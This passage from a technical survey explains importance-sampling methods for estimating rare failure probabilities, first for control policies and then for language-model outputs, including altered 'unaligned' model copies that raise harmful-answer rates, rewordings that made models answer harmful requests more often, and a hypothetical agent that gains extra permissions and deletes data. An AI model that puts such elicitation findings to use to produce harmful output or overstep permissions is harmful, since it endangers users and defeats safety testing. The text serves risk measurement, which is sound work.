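In the last row the policy has already failed, so the proposal goes back to the base probability. A rollout with disturbances at the first and third steps has weight

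$$\frac{0.01}{0.668}\times\frac{0.99}{0.4975}\times\frac{0.01}{1} = 2.98\times10^{-4},$$

and every other rollout that the proposal can produce has the same weight.

No constant disturbance probability achieves this. The best is 2/3 at every step. With that setting, about 26 percent of rollouts don't fail, and another 30 percent have three disturbances, which happens in only one of every 298 failures under the base distribution. The relative variance is about 1.2 per rollout, so a relative error of 10 percent takes 124 rollouts, compared with 335,000 for plain Monte Carlo and one for the ideal proposal. Choosing a different probability for each step in advance does no better, because the right probability at the second step depends on the outcome of the first.

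In some problems, ignoring the state does much more harm. Bassamboo, Juneja and Zeevi (2005), in *Importance Sampling Simulation in the Presence of Heavy Tails*, study a random walk that drifts downwards and fails if it reaches a high level before dropping below zero. Its steps have heavy tails, so the chance of a jump falls only as a power of the jump's size. Such a walk usually fails through one huge jump, which can come at any step. A proposal that ignores the state has to make huge jumps more likely at every step, which leaves less probability for smaller ones. Failing rollouts with many moderate jumps before the huge one then get enormous weights.

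Bassamboo and colleagues prove that no such proposal can be asymptotically efficient. For a queue whose service times have a tail exponent of 2, their bound implies that the number of runs must grow at least roughly as fast as the cube root of $1/\mu$. In their simulations, a state-dependent proposal based on an approximation of $V$ came close to the theoretical best, but did worse for busier queues.

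### Working with approximate failure probabilities

The formula for $q^*$ contains $V(s_1)$, the number that the test is supposed to find. In practice the tester uses an approximation $v$ and rescales the probabilities at each state so that they sum to 1. The weight of a rollout becomes

$$w(\tau) = \frac{v(s_1)}{v(s_{T+1})}\prod_{t=1}^{T} n(s_t), \qquad n(s) = \sum_x d(x \mid s)\,\frac{v(s')}{v(s)} .$$

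If $v$ is exact, every $n(s)$ is 1. Multiplying $v$ by a constant changes nothing, as with the failure predictor earlier. The estimate's relative error depends on how much the product of the $n(s)$ values varies between failing rollouts. If the logarithm of $n$ varies independently from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.05, the relative variance after 100 steps is about 0.28, and 28 rollouts are enough for a 10 percent relative error. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the relative variance is about 54, and the tester needs about 5,400 rollouts for the same error.

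L'Ecuyer and Tuffin found that even a crude $v$ can work well. Their system had three types of components that break down and get repaired, and it failed when fewer than two components of any type were working. They set $v$ to the total probability of the three simplest routes to failure, in which components of only one type break down. With twelve components of each type and very rare breakdowns, the true failure probability was $3.9 \times 10^{-28}$, and $v$ at the start was 11 times too low. The estimate from about a million runs was still correct to two digits, with a relative variance of only 0.9 per run. An older rule raised the overall chance of a breakdown regardless of how close the system was to failure. Its estimate was $1.8 \times 10^{-40}$, 12 orders of magnitude too low.

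The shortcut worked less well when breakdowns were 100 times more frequent, because many more routes to failure then mattered. Its relative variance rose to about 44,000, though plain Monte Carlo would still have been several hundred times worse.

*Path-ZVA* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2018) automates the search for the most likely routes to failure and proves that the relative error of its estimator stays bounded as component failures become rarer. But its method, like that of L'Ecuyer and Tuffin, needs the probability of every relevant transition. A simulator running a neural network policy does not supply these probabilities, so the tester has to learn $v$ from rollouts.

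### Learning from single transitions

In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the expected total reward from each state. $V$ is the value function for a reward of 1 on failure and 0 otherwise, and its defining equation is a Bellman equation. Temporal-difference learning is a standard way to estimate value functions without waiting for the episode to end. After each transition, it moves the old state's estimate a little towards the reward plus the new state's estimate. *Adaptive importance sampling technique for Markov chains using stochastic approximation* (2006) combines this kind of learning with importance sampling, updating the proposal after every transition.

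That method assumes that the tester knows every transition probability and can change all of them. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, assume much less. In their setting a rare event, such as a broken network link, occurs in state $s$ with a known probability $\varepsilon(s)$, and the tester can change only that probability. The best value is

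$$\varepsilon^*(s) = \frac{A(s)}{A(s)+B(s)},$$

where $A(s)$ is the part of the state's value that comes from transitions in which the rare event happens and $B(s)$ is the rest. The algorithm keeps running estimates of both parts, using their absolute sizes if rewards can be negative, and never lets the sampling probability get too close to 0 or 1.

On small random problems with a rare-event probability of 0.001, this did almost as well as controlling every transition. Both methods beat ordinary temporal-difference learning, even though it used 2,300 times as many transitions. Frank and colleagues also evaluated a policy that builds a telecommunications network between ten cities. Each link failed about once in four years, and the algorithm converged to simulating a failure every 54 days. It found the policy's value quickly, while the ordinary method's estimates varied widely and converged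 slowly.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, extend the idea to larger problems with a method called Accelerated Policy Evaluation. They treat the environment as an adversary that chooses disturbances, such as the actions of another driver. After each transition, the method updates $v(s)$ with the importance-weighted value of the next state, then resets the probability of the sampled disturbance to $d(x \mid s)\,v(s')/v(s)$, with a small minimum to keep the weights bounded. For problems with a finite number of states and actions, they prove that both $v$ and the proposal converge to the ideal ones. In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.004, the method converged in about 550 episodes, compared with 19,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

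For continuous states, they represent $v$ by a Gaussian process and the proposal by a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into draws from a complicated distribution. One test was a left turn across the path of another car, where the probability of a crash was $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$. Under the learned proposal, 75 percent of the episodes ended in a crash. Xu and colleagues report that the method converged to the true value within about 1,000 episodes. But over five repetitions its estimates averaged $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$ with a standard deviation of $2.9 \times 10^{-6}$, so the estimates indicate little more than the order of magnitude.

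The cross-entropy method estimated practically zero in all five repetitions. Its root-mean-square error was $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$, lower than the $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ of Accelerated Policy Evaluation, because an estimate of zero is off by no more than the true value. Comparing only these errors would therefore favor the method that estimated practically no risk. In a lunar-landing test with a failure probability of 0.0013, plain Monte Carlo did as well on average as Accelerated Policy Evaluation, with a third of the spread.

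These estimates are values of the learned function $v(s_1)$, so they include any errors in the Gaussian process. A tester can avoid this by freezing the learned proposal, drawing fresh rollouts from it and averaging their weighted outcomes, which gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error.

### Fitting the proposal to whole rollouts

The step proposal can also be fitted directly, without a value function. *Asymptotic optimality of the cross-entropy method for Markov chain problems* (2010) shows that if the cross-entropy method can choose every transition probability separately, its ideal solution is the zero-variance proposal. Rollouts that fail under the base distribution also follow a step-by-step process, so a sufficiently flexible step proposal can match their distribution exactly.

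*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network that takes the state and returns the mean and spread of a normally distributed disturbance. It trains the network in the usual loop of rising thresholds. Each round raises the probability of the disturbances in the worst rollouts, in proportion to each rollout's weight, which resembles policy-gradient algorithms in reinforcement learning. A second version learns the probability of failure after each disturbance in each state and fits the proposal to the formula for $q^*$.

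The test system was an inverted pendulum, which a simple controller has to keep upright for 20 steps while random torques push it. It can fall left or right, and falls in about 2 of every 100,000 episodes. With 50,000 episodes per trial, the first version's estimates were 51 percent too low on average and varied by only 2 percentage points between trials. The proposal usually covered falls in only one direction.

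Corso and colleagues then trained two proposals together, assigning each rollout to the proposal more likely to produce it and updating each proposal only on its own rollouts. The two specialized in different directions, and the average error fell to −4 percent, with a standard deviation of 12. With two proposals, the version that learned failure probabilities did worse, with an average error of −19 percent, possibly because each proposal spread across both directions.

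Subtracting a learned baseline, a common way to reduce noise in policy gradients, made the errors larger, perhaps because the network could not represent such tiny values accurately. Adding draws from the base distribution, another standard remedy, did not improve the estimates. In early experiments, both versions failed when the disturbance at each step had many dimensions.

### A smoothed target and Markov chain updates

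Delecki and colleagues use almost the same kind of proposal but train it differently. Weighted maximum likelihood is unreliable early in training, when a few rollouts with huge weights dominate the fit. Instead, they keep a set of rollouts that gradually comes to resemble a sample of failures, and fit the proposal to that set without weights.

Each round has three steps:

1. Draw one new rollout from the current proposal for each rollout in the set.
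2. Compare each new rollout $\tau'$ with the old one $\tau$, and replace the old one with probability $\min(1, \tilde w(\tau')/\tilde w(\tau))$.
3. Adjust the network to make the disturbances in the updated set more likely.

The second step is a Metropolis-Hastings update, a standard Markov chain method for sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant. Here the target distribution is a smoothed version of the failures. With $L$ for the loss and $c$ for the failure threshold,

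$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto \frac{p(\tau)}{1+e^{-(L(\tau)-c)/\beta}}, \qquad \tilde w(\tau) = \frac{\tilde p(\tau)}{q(\tau)} .$$

Without smoothing, every safe rollout would have a target density of zero, so the set could not move towards failure until a rollout failed. With the paper's value of $\beta = 0.01$, a rollout whose loss is 0.05 below the threshold keeps about 0.7 percent of its density, so rollouts closer to failure can replace safer ones from the start. The smoothing affects only the training. The final estimate counts real failures and uses the exact weights of all rollouts from every round.

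The update also helps preserve unusual failures. If a rollout fails in a way that the proposal rarely produces, $q(\tau)$ is small and $\tilde w(\tau)$ is large, so new rollouts seldom replace it in the set, and it shifts the proposal towards its region. This works only if some rollout reaches that region.

In *An Importance Sampling Method Based on a One-Step Look-Ahead Density*, Botev, L'Ecuyer and Tuffin (2011) had already used Markov chains to sample from the zero-variance distribution before building a proposal. Delecki and colleagues alternate between sampling and building the proposal, and use neural networks to handle long episodes.

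### Results on four systems

The experiments tested the method on the inverted pendulum and three other systems. In the crosswalk test, a car approaches a pedestrian, and the disturbances change how the pedestrian moves and what the car perceives. In the aircraft test, a collision-avoidance system has to keep clear of an intruding aircraft whose vertical speed changes. In the last test, an automatic system has to pull an F-16 out of a dive despite errors in the plane's measured orientation and rotation. Each F-16 episode has 200 steps with six disturbances per step, for a total of 1,200 random numbers.

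The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value, plus or minus the spread between trials. Each method had 10 trials of 50,000 episodes.

| System | Steps | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | Corso and colleagues | Delecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | $1.96 \times 10^{-5}$ | −39 ± 99 | −54 ± 5 | −41 ± 28 | −4 ± 6 |
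| Crosswalk | 100 | $5.90 \times 10^{-5}$ | 15 ± 36 | −22 ± 11 | −26 ± 55 | −2 ± 13 |
| Aircraft | 40 | $2.23 \times 10^{-5}$ | 30 ± 55 | −18 ± 50 | −91 ± 10 | −5 ± 27 |
| F-16 | 200 | $6.59 \times 10^{-5}$ | 39 ± 88 | 63 ± 175 | −91 ± 45 | 6 ± 10 |

On the simulated pendulum, the cross-entropy baseline pushed in only one direction and found one of the two kinds of fall. Its estimates were 54 percent too low and differed little between trials, so repeating the test would not have revealed the error. The baseline missed a failure region, as in the earlier two-sided example.

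The new method covered both directions with a single normal proposal per state. The proposal pushed the pendulum further in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning, so it did not have to choose a direction at the start. Corso and colleagues' single proposal could in principle have done the same, which suggests it failed because of its training rather than because normal disturbances are too simple.

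To match the spread of the new method's estimates, plain Monte Carlo would need about 14 million episodes for the pendulum, 1.5 million for the F-16, 1 million for the crosswalk and 600,000 for the aircraft. That is about 12 to 280 times as many episodes as the new method needs. The new method's total includes the episodes used for training, which O'Kelly and colleagues' comparison leaves out, but the ratios don't account for the time spent training the networks.

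The average errors of a few percent are too small to interpret because the reference values are themselves uncertain. They come from 10 million plain episodes, which for the pendulum means about 196 failures and a relative error of 7 percent. These tests also used failure probabilities high enough to check with plain Monte Carlo, and such a check would not be practical at one in a billion.

### Work since 2025

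Much of the newer work on learning $V$ comes from molecular simulation, where researchers study how a molecule gets from one stable arrangement to another. The committor function is the probability that the molecule reaches the second arrangement before returning to the first, and it plays the same role as $V$. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) traces the use of neural networks for this function to a 2019 paper by Khoo and colleagues.

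Kim and Cai (2026), in *Accelerated Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulation via Neural Network–Driven Importance Sampling*, use the same step formula as $q^*$. They train a network to approximate the logarithm of the committor function, because near the starting arrangement the function can be too small for a computer to store accurately. They warn that small errors in the approximation drastically raise the variance, which they reduce with a branching technique. Their test systems had 2 and 14 dimensions, the larger being about the size of the F-16 test, which has 13 state variables.

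Training data remain the main difficulty, because ordinary simulation produces hardly any transitions. *Estimating Committor Functions via Deep Adaptive Sampling on Rare Transition Paths* (2025) uses a generative model to place training points in the region between the two arrangements. In *Approximating committor functions*, Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026) alternate between learning the function and using it to guide a splitting method, which produces more transitions. Their approach needs only the two end states to start. It may suit policy testing better than placing points freely, since many simulators can't start from an arbitrary state.

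Other researchers have avoided changing the sampling at every step. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) builds a proposal over the simple random numbers that a normalizing flow turns into scenarios, and tests it on three simulated autonomous systems. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies importance sampling to the starting conditions and adds error guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples.

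A language model's output is also a long episode, with one step per token. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* alters the model's weights, which changes the sampling distribution at every step at once.

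## Proposals for the outputs of language-model agents

When the policy is a language model, a rollout is the text it generates from a prompt $x$. The model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), drawing each from a distribution that depends on everything before it. For an output $y$ of $L$ tokens, the importance weight is again a product with one ratio per step,

$$w(y) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{p(y_\ell \mid x, y_{<\ell})}{q(y_\ell \mid x, y_{<\ell})},$$

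where $y_{<\ell}$ is the output so far. The failure is often a yes-or-no judgement on the whole output, such as whether an agent's commands deleted important data.

The zero-variance proposal would require knowing the probability that each unfinished output will end in failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* counts about $10^{47}$ possible outputs of just ten tokens for GPT-2 Small, which is too many to enumerate. Methods that approach failure through a series of rising thresholds also can't work with a yes-or-no judgement alone, because it has no intermediate values.

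The base distribution depends on the sampling settings. An estimate made at temperature 1, where the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, does not apply to a product that runs at a lower temperature, because lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens even rarer.

### Random prompts and random outputs

A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because a prompt leads to it in only a few of its possible outputs. The overall failure probability averages over prompts and outputs.

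Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random prompt would make a small model choose a particular token. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the prompt was the only source of randomness. Wu and Hilton drew about 4.3 billion prompts from each of eight artificial distributions to find the true probabilities. They then tested estimators on tokens with probabilities from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, allowing each estimator 65,536 runs of the model.

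Two of the estimators used importance sampling. One raised the probability of prompt tokens that favoured the target, treating each position separately. The other used a Markov chain to sample whole prompts, so it could also find tokens that matter only in combination. Another approach fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated into its tail, which does not require finding any prompt that triggers the event. Importance sampling was more accurate than this extrapolation, and both beat plain Monte Carlo. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues the work on activations for the same range of probabilities.

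In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the risk over prompts without access to the model's internals. They use a second language model to map random numbers to prompts, then apply subset simulation to find prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive outputs. The method worked on ten open-weight models and two commercial ones. But the estimated probabilities depend heavily on the second model, because it defines the base distribution. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as reference values for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

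### Sampling from an altered copy

For a fixed prompt, Angell and colleagues sample from a copy of the model altered to produce harmful outputs more often. The copy has the same parameters but runs with shifted internal activations, and one number sets the size of the shift. A larger shift produces more harmful outputs but makes the importance weights more uneven.

Two adjustments keep the copy close to the original. The first mixes the two models at every token, giving the original a share $\alpha$. Each token's ratio is then at most $1/\alpha$, but the bound on the weight of an $L$-token reply is $\alpha^{-L}$, or about $10^{30}$ for an equal mixture and 100 tokens. The second switches back to the original after the first few tokens, which makes every later ratio exactly 1. With an equal mixture for the first ten tokens and the original afterwards, the weight cannot exceed 1,024. Switching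 back suits failures that depend mainly on how the reply begins.

Angell and colleagues choose the settings by the cross-entropy criterion. They generate outputs under randomly chosen settings and pick the setting that gives the harmful outputs the highest weighted log probability. They do this on a tenth of the test queries, then use that one setting for all the test queries. The method needs harmful examples both to find the shift and to choose the settings.

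The experiments tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74 percent of the requests had at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling with 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with plain Monte Carlo using 10,000. For flattery and made-up facts in reply to ordinary questions, 500 samples were enough, a 20-fold reduction.

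This agreement is weak evidence for the smallest probabilities. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 samples contains one harmful output on average, and 37 percent of such sets contain none. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which plain Monte Carlo found no harmful outputs, so the remaining reference values at this probability are about 60 percent too high on average. At 1 in 100,000, about a tenth of requests would stay in the comparison, all with reference values at least ten times too high. The test can therefore confirm only the rough size of probabilities near $10^{-4}$, and it provides almost no evidence about smaller ones.

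The method also produced much smaller estimates. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to 0.0015. The higher figure could be checked with a few thousand ordinary samples. The lower one might be correct, but a proposal that missed the model's usual ways of failing would also give a tiny estimate. Separate sampling confirmed that wording matters. With 100 ordinary samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the original requests and to 61 percent of their worst rewordings.

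### Learning a change to the weights

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* trains the altered copy without any examples of the failure. Because a yes-or-no event gives no gradient, the method uses a differentiable stand-in, $S$, that should rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that a certain word appears, $S$ is the average log probability of that word over all positions. For a batch of $B$ outputs from the current proposal, training increases

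$$\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[S(y_i) - \lambda R(y_i)\big],$$

where $R$ adds up the KL divergences from the proposal's next-token distribution to the original model's. The penalty $\lambda R$ keeps the proposal from changing more than it needs to.

The method adjusts $\lambda$ during training by monitoring the effective sample size, which as a share of the batch is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{B\sum_i w_i^2} .$$

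If the share falls below a target, $\lambda$ rises. The target is 0.5 percent until the event appears in a tenth of the outputs. After that, the method uses only the outputs with the event, and the target rises to 10 percent.

Neither control can reveal a kind of failure that the proposal never produces, because both use only the proposal's outputs. The stand-in must therefore favour every important way of failing, even if it also favours harmless outputs. Suppose the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data. A stand-in that rewards any delete command would waste some draws on attempts that lack permission, but it would cover every successful deletion that uses such a command. A stand-in based on one way of gaining permission would miss failures in which the agent gained it another way.

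The researchers tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. Outputs were 10 to 50 tokens long. In most tests the event was that one chosen token appeared, because the true probability of this is easy to calculate. Ordinary outputs almost never contain the token, but at every position the model gives the probability that it comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, and averaging the sums over many outputs, gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. About a million ordinary outputs gave a relative error of 0.74 percent for an event with probability $4 \times 10^{-9}$.

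At that rate, about 5,600 ordinary outputs would give a relative error of 10 percent, so a tester interested in a single token would not need importance sampling. These events are useful for checking a method meant for failures without such a shortcut.

The table shows the savings over plain Monte Carlo on GPT-2 Small with 10-token outputs when 95 percent of estimates must fall within a factor of ten of the true value.

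| Event | Probability | Saving in samples | Saving in compute, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "people" in order | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 113-fold | 0.42-fold (a loss) |
| "a", "the", "king" in order | $3.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 388-fold | 1.4-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2,090-fold | 35-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 196-fold | 11-fold |
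| One rare token | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 250,000-fold | 1,750-fold |

For single tokens in the last range, the average saving in compute was above 800-fold at every output length and accuracy level shown. At 50 tokens, an estimate took about 37 minutes on one GPU, compared with 25 days for plain Monte Carlo. But each proposal takes 38,400 outputs to train, so at the probabilities near $10^{-4}$ that Angell and colleagues studied, training can use more compute than it saves. The savings were much smaller when several words had to appear in any order, because the proposal has to cover more ways for the event to happen.

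The standard importance-weighted cross-entropy method made little progress on these problems. It raised the frequency of three token events by factors of only about 1.4 to 9, and two of those factors are based on a single occurrence.

### An error of 1.2 orders of magnitude

With 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 Small's token events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$ averaged about 1.2 orders of magnitude. For a typical event, 95 percent of estimates therefore fall within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

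Suppose a developer estimates a failure probability of $10^{-8}$ for a system with a billion uses a day. This predicts ten failures a day, but with an error of this size the true number could be anywhere from 0.6 to 160. The estimate can still distinguish a one-in-100-million failure from a one-in-100,000 failure, whereas plain Monte Carlo with 128 samples would almost certainly return zero in either case. But to conclude that the probability is below $10^{-7}$, the developer would need an estimate below about $6 \times 10^{-9}$.

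Even this range applies only if the new event is as easy to estimate as the tested ones. A developer cannot measure the error on a real failure, because that requires knowing the failure's true probability.

The effective sample size can make an estimate look more accurate than it is. If the event appears in a share $r$ of the draws, and the effective sample size is a share $e$ of those draws, the relative variance per draw is $1/(re) - 1$. With $r = 0.3$, a typical value in these tests, and $e$ at its 10 percent target, that is about 32, so an estimate from 128 draws should have a relative error of about 50 percent. Such estimates would usually fall well within a factor of 16 of the true value. The measured error is larger, as expected if most batches miss the largest weights.

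### From 50 tokens to an agent task

The researchers used small models because they needed to repeat each estimate many times for hundreds of events. The single-token tests alone took about 25 million passes through a model, each on 128 sequences. The method can run on larger models, but it needed about four times as many samples on Gemma-2 as on GPT-2 Small for comparable token events.

A factor-of-ten estimate needed about 350 samples at 10 tokens, 255 at 30 and 1,100 at 50. An agent working on software may write tens of thousands of tokens, and even if the weights' second moment were only 1.001 per token, it would multiply to about 480 million over 20,000 tokens. These tests don't show whether training can keep the weights under control at that length.

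Text from other sources, such as a web page, a tool's result or a user's reply, cancels out of the weight, as a simulator's dynamics do. Angell and colleagues write out this extension for conversations with a simulated user but have not tested it, and any estimate would reflect the simulated user's behaviour. For models that reason before answering, the weight must also include the reasoning tokens, even if only the final answer is judged for failure.

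Estimating the probability of a realistic agent failure also requires a good stand-in for that failure. The stand-ins used in the tests closely matched the events, and a preliminary experiment showed larger errors when they did not.

### Markov chains without a trained proposal

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) samples rare outputs without training a proposal. The method scores each output, for example by how hard the text is to read, and uses exponential tilting to make extreme scores more likely. A Markov chain samples from the tilted distribution by cutting the current text at a random point, having the original model write a new ending, and accepting or rejecting the result. Because the new ending comes from the model itself, its probability cancels in the acceptance ratio, and for outputs of fixed length the chance of acceptance depends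 only on the change in score. The tester therefore needs only completions, which many commercial interfaces provide.

Dorman and colleagues run the chain with increasingly strong tilts and combine the samples with ordinary outputs. Overlap between neighbouring tilts links the tail to the base distribution. On a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling did with a similar number of tokens. Doubling the length of the chains still changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%, so those are reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

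The method needs a score that changes gradually. For a yes-or-no failure, Dorman and colleagues recommend a smooth proxy that correlates with the failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tested the method on five token events, using the token's average log probability as the score.

| True probability | Learned proposal | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
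| $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 |
| $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |

The Markov chain had 38 percent more compute but never produced any of the three rarest events. The developers of the competing method ran this comparison and used the same tilts for every event, so tuning the tilts might have helped the chain. They also warn that such chains can pass a standard convergence check without ever reaching the event.

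### Extrapolating to more queries

Jones and colleagues address a different question: how dangerous the worst query is likely to be when a model receives far more queries than the test included. They measure the probability of the harmful behaviour for each test query and extrapolate from the ten highest values. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme-value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail,

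$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) \approx A + B\log n ,$$

where $A$ and $B$ come from a straight-line fit.

Suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. Ignoring its sign, the exponent falls from 6 to 4, so it is multiplied by two thirds. Under the formula, the same happens with each further tenfold increase in queries, which gives exponents of 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst query in 10,000 would have a failure probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

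In tests with 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries and up to 90,000 simulated deployment queries, 72 percent of the forecasts were within an order of magnitude of the actual worst case. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining forecasts must have been far off. About a third of forecasts were too low. The result depends heavily on which queries are in the test, and the method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as those in the test.

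The forecasts need each query's failure probability as an input. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword instead, because measuring the failure probability by repeated sampling takes too much compute. Importance sampling could supply better inputs. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest, with good results. But the rewordings came from only 309 original requests, and a random split puts versions of nearly every original in both groups, so the test doesn't show how well the predictions work for new topics.

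### When the judge makes mistakes

For harmful outputs, the yes-or-no judgement usually comes from another language model, and its errors can matter more than sampling noise. Let $s$ be the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The share of outputs that it flags is then

$$s\mu + f(1-\mu).$$

Suppose the true failure rate $\mu$ is 1 in 10,000, and the judge catches every harmful output but wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs. The flagged share is $0.0001 + 0.0009999$, or about 0.0011. This is 11 times the true rate, and ten out of 11 flags are wrong. More samples would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Missed failures do less damage at this rate, unless the judge misses an entire kind of harm. A judge that caught half of the harmful outputs and made no false flags would estimate half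 the true rate.

To subtract the false flags and estimate the true rate to within about 50 percent, the tester must know $f$ to within 0.00005, or 5 percent of its value. Measuring $f$ that accurately takes about 400 false flags, and therefore about 400,000 outputs known to be harmless.

The judge's false flags can still distort an estimate made by importance sampling, but most tests may not reveal the problem. Suppose half of the altered copy's outputs are harmful and the rest resemble the original model's ordinary outputs. A harmful output then has a weight of about 0.0002 and a harmless one a weight of about 2. In a test of 500 draws, the judge wrongly flags 0.25 outputs on average. About 78 percent of such tests contain no false flag and give an estimate near the true 0.0001. In the others, each false flag adds about $2/500 = 0.004$, which is 40 times the true rate. A tester should therefore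 read the flagged outputs with the largest weights, because one mistake among them can account for nearly all of the estimate.

Comparing importance sampling with plain Monte Carlo won't reveal a judge's false flags if both methods use that judge. False flags also affect the finding that repeated sampling eventually produces harmful answers. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs, it would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests after 10,000 samples each, even if the model never produced a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues found a flagged answer for 74 percent of requests with Llama-3.1-8B but 18 percent with Olmo-3-7B. If false flags were equally likely for every request, the Olmo result implies that their rate would be at most about 1 in 50,000 for that model, but the rate for Llama's answers could be different.

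## Guarding, checking and reporting the estimate

Testers can limit the damage from a poor proposal and can check a finished estimate in several ways. Most of these measures deal well with large weights in the sample, but few reveal a kind of failure that no draw has produced.

### Defensive mixtures

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed taking a fixed share $\lambda$ of the draws from the base distribution $p$ and the rest from the fitted proposal $q_0$. The weight then has a cap:

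$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\lambda p(x) + (1-\lambda)q_0(x)} \le \frac1\lambda .$$

A 10 percent share caps every weight at 10. Hesterberg generally uses between 10 and 50 percent, with more for harder problems.

Since no failure can have a weight above $1/\lambda$, the variance is at most about $1/\lambda$ times that of plain Monte Carlo, however bad $q_0$ is. The drawback is that a share of the draws almost never fail. When the policy fails above 4 and $q_0$ is $N(4,1)$, a 10 percent share raises the number of draws needed for a 10 percent relative error from 450 to about 510. The variance grows proportionally more when the proposal is nearly perfect. With the exponential that starts at 4 and has mean 1/4, the same share raises the relative variance per draw from 0.01 to 0.12.

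In the two-sided example, where the policy also fails below $-4$, the same mixture cuts the relative variance from $10^{15}$ to about 79,000, which is still five times that of plain Monte Carlo. A draw lands among the missed failures only when it comes from the base distribution and falls below $-4$, which happens about once in 316,000 draws. In 97 percent of tests with 10,000 draws, the sample contains no such failure and the estimate is still half the true probability. In the rest, the estimate is at least 16 times the true value, because a single failure with weight 10 adds 0.001 to it.

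The base draws serve as a small plain test. If 1,000 of them include no failure outside the region that $q_0$ covers, then by the $3/N$ rule the uncovered failures have a probability below 0.003, with 95 percent confidence. The test rules out only probabilities above that bound, which is a hundred times the estimate itself. Hesterberg recommends drawing exactly $\lambda N$ scenarios from $p$ instead of choosing at random each time, which lowers the variance without adding draws.

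For long episodes, the tester should choose between the base distribution and the proposal once per rollout. The weight is then $1/(\lambda + (1-\lambda)R)$, where $R$ is the product of $q_0/p$ over all steps. This weight stays below $1/\lambda$ at any episode length. Mixing at every step, as Angell and colleagues did at every token, gives no useful cap on the weight for long episodes.

### Combining several proposals

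A mixture can also contain one proposal for each known way of failing. Hesterberg modeled an electricity company that burns oil when its other sources fall short in winter. Bad conditions in one or more of three months could exhaust the oil stock. A mixture of the base distribution and one tilted proposal was 12 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo at estimating the probability of a shortage. With seven tilted proposals, one for each combination of months, the mixture was 55 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo.

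The weight's denominator should be the density of the whole mixture, whichever component produced the draw. Elvira and Martino report that this never gives a higher variance than dividing by the density of that component alone. Suppose the mixture consists of $N(4,1)$ and $N(-4,1)$ in equal parts, and a draw from the first lands at $-4$. Dividing by the first component's density gives a weight of about 26 billion, while dividing by the mixture's gives about 0.0007. The only extra work is evaluating every component's density at every draw, which usually takes far less time than running the policy.

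Regression can reduce the variance further. Each component $q_j$ integrates to 1, so its ratio to the mixture density averages exactly 1 over draws from the mixture. In an actual sample the average is slightly off, and the tester can use these known errors to correct the estimate. Owen gives a bound that Owen and Zhou proved in 2000: with the best regression coefficients, the variance is at most

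$$\min_j \frac{\sigma_j^2}{N\alpha_j},$$

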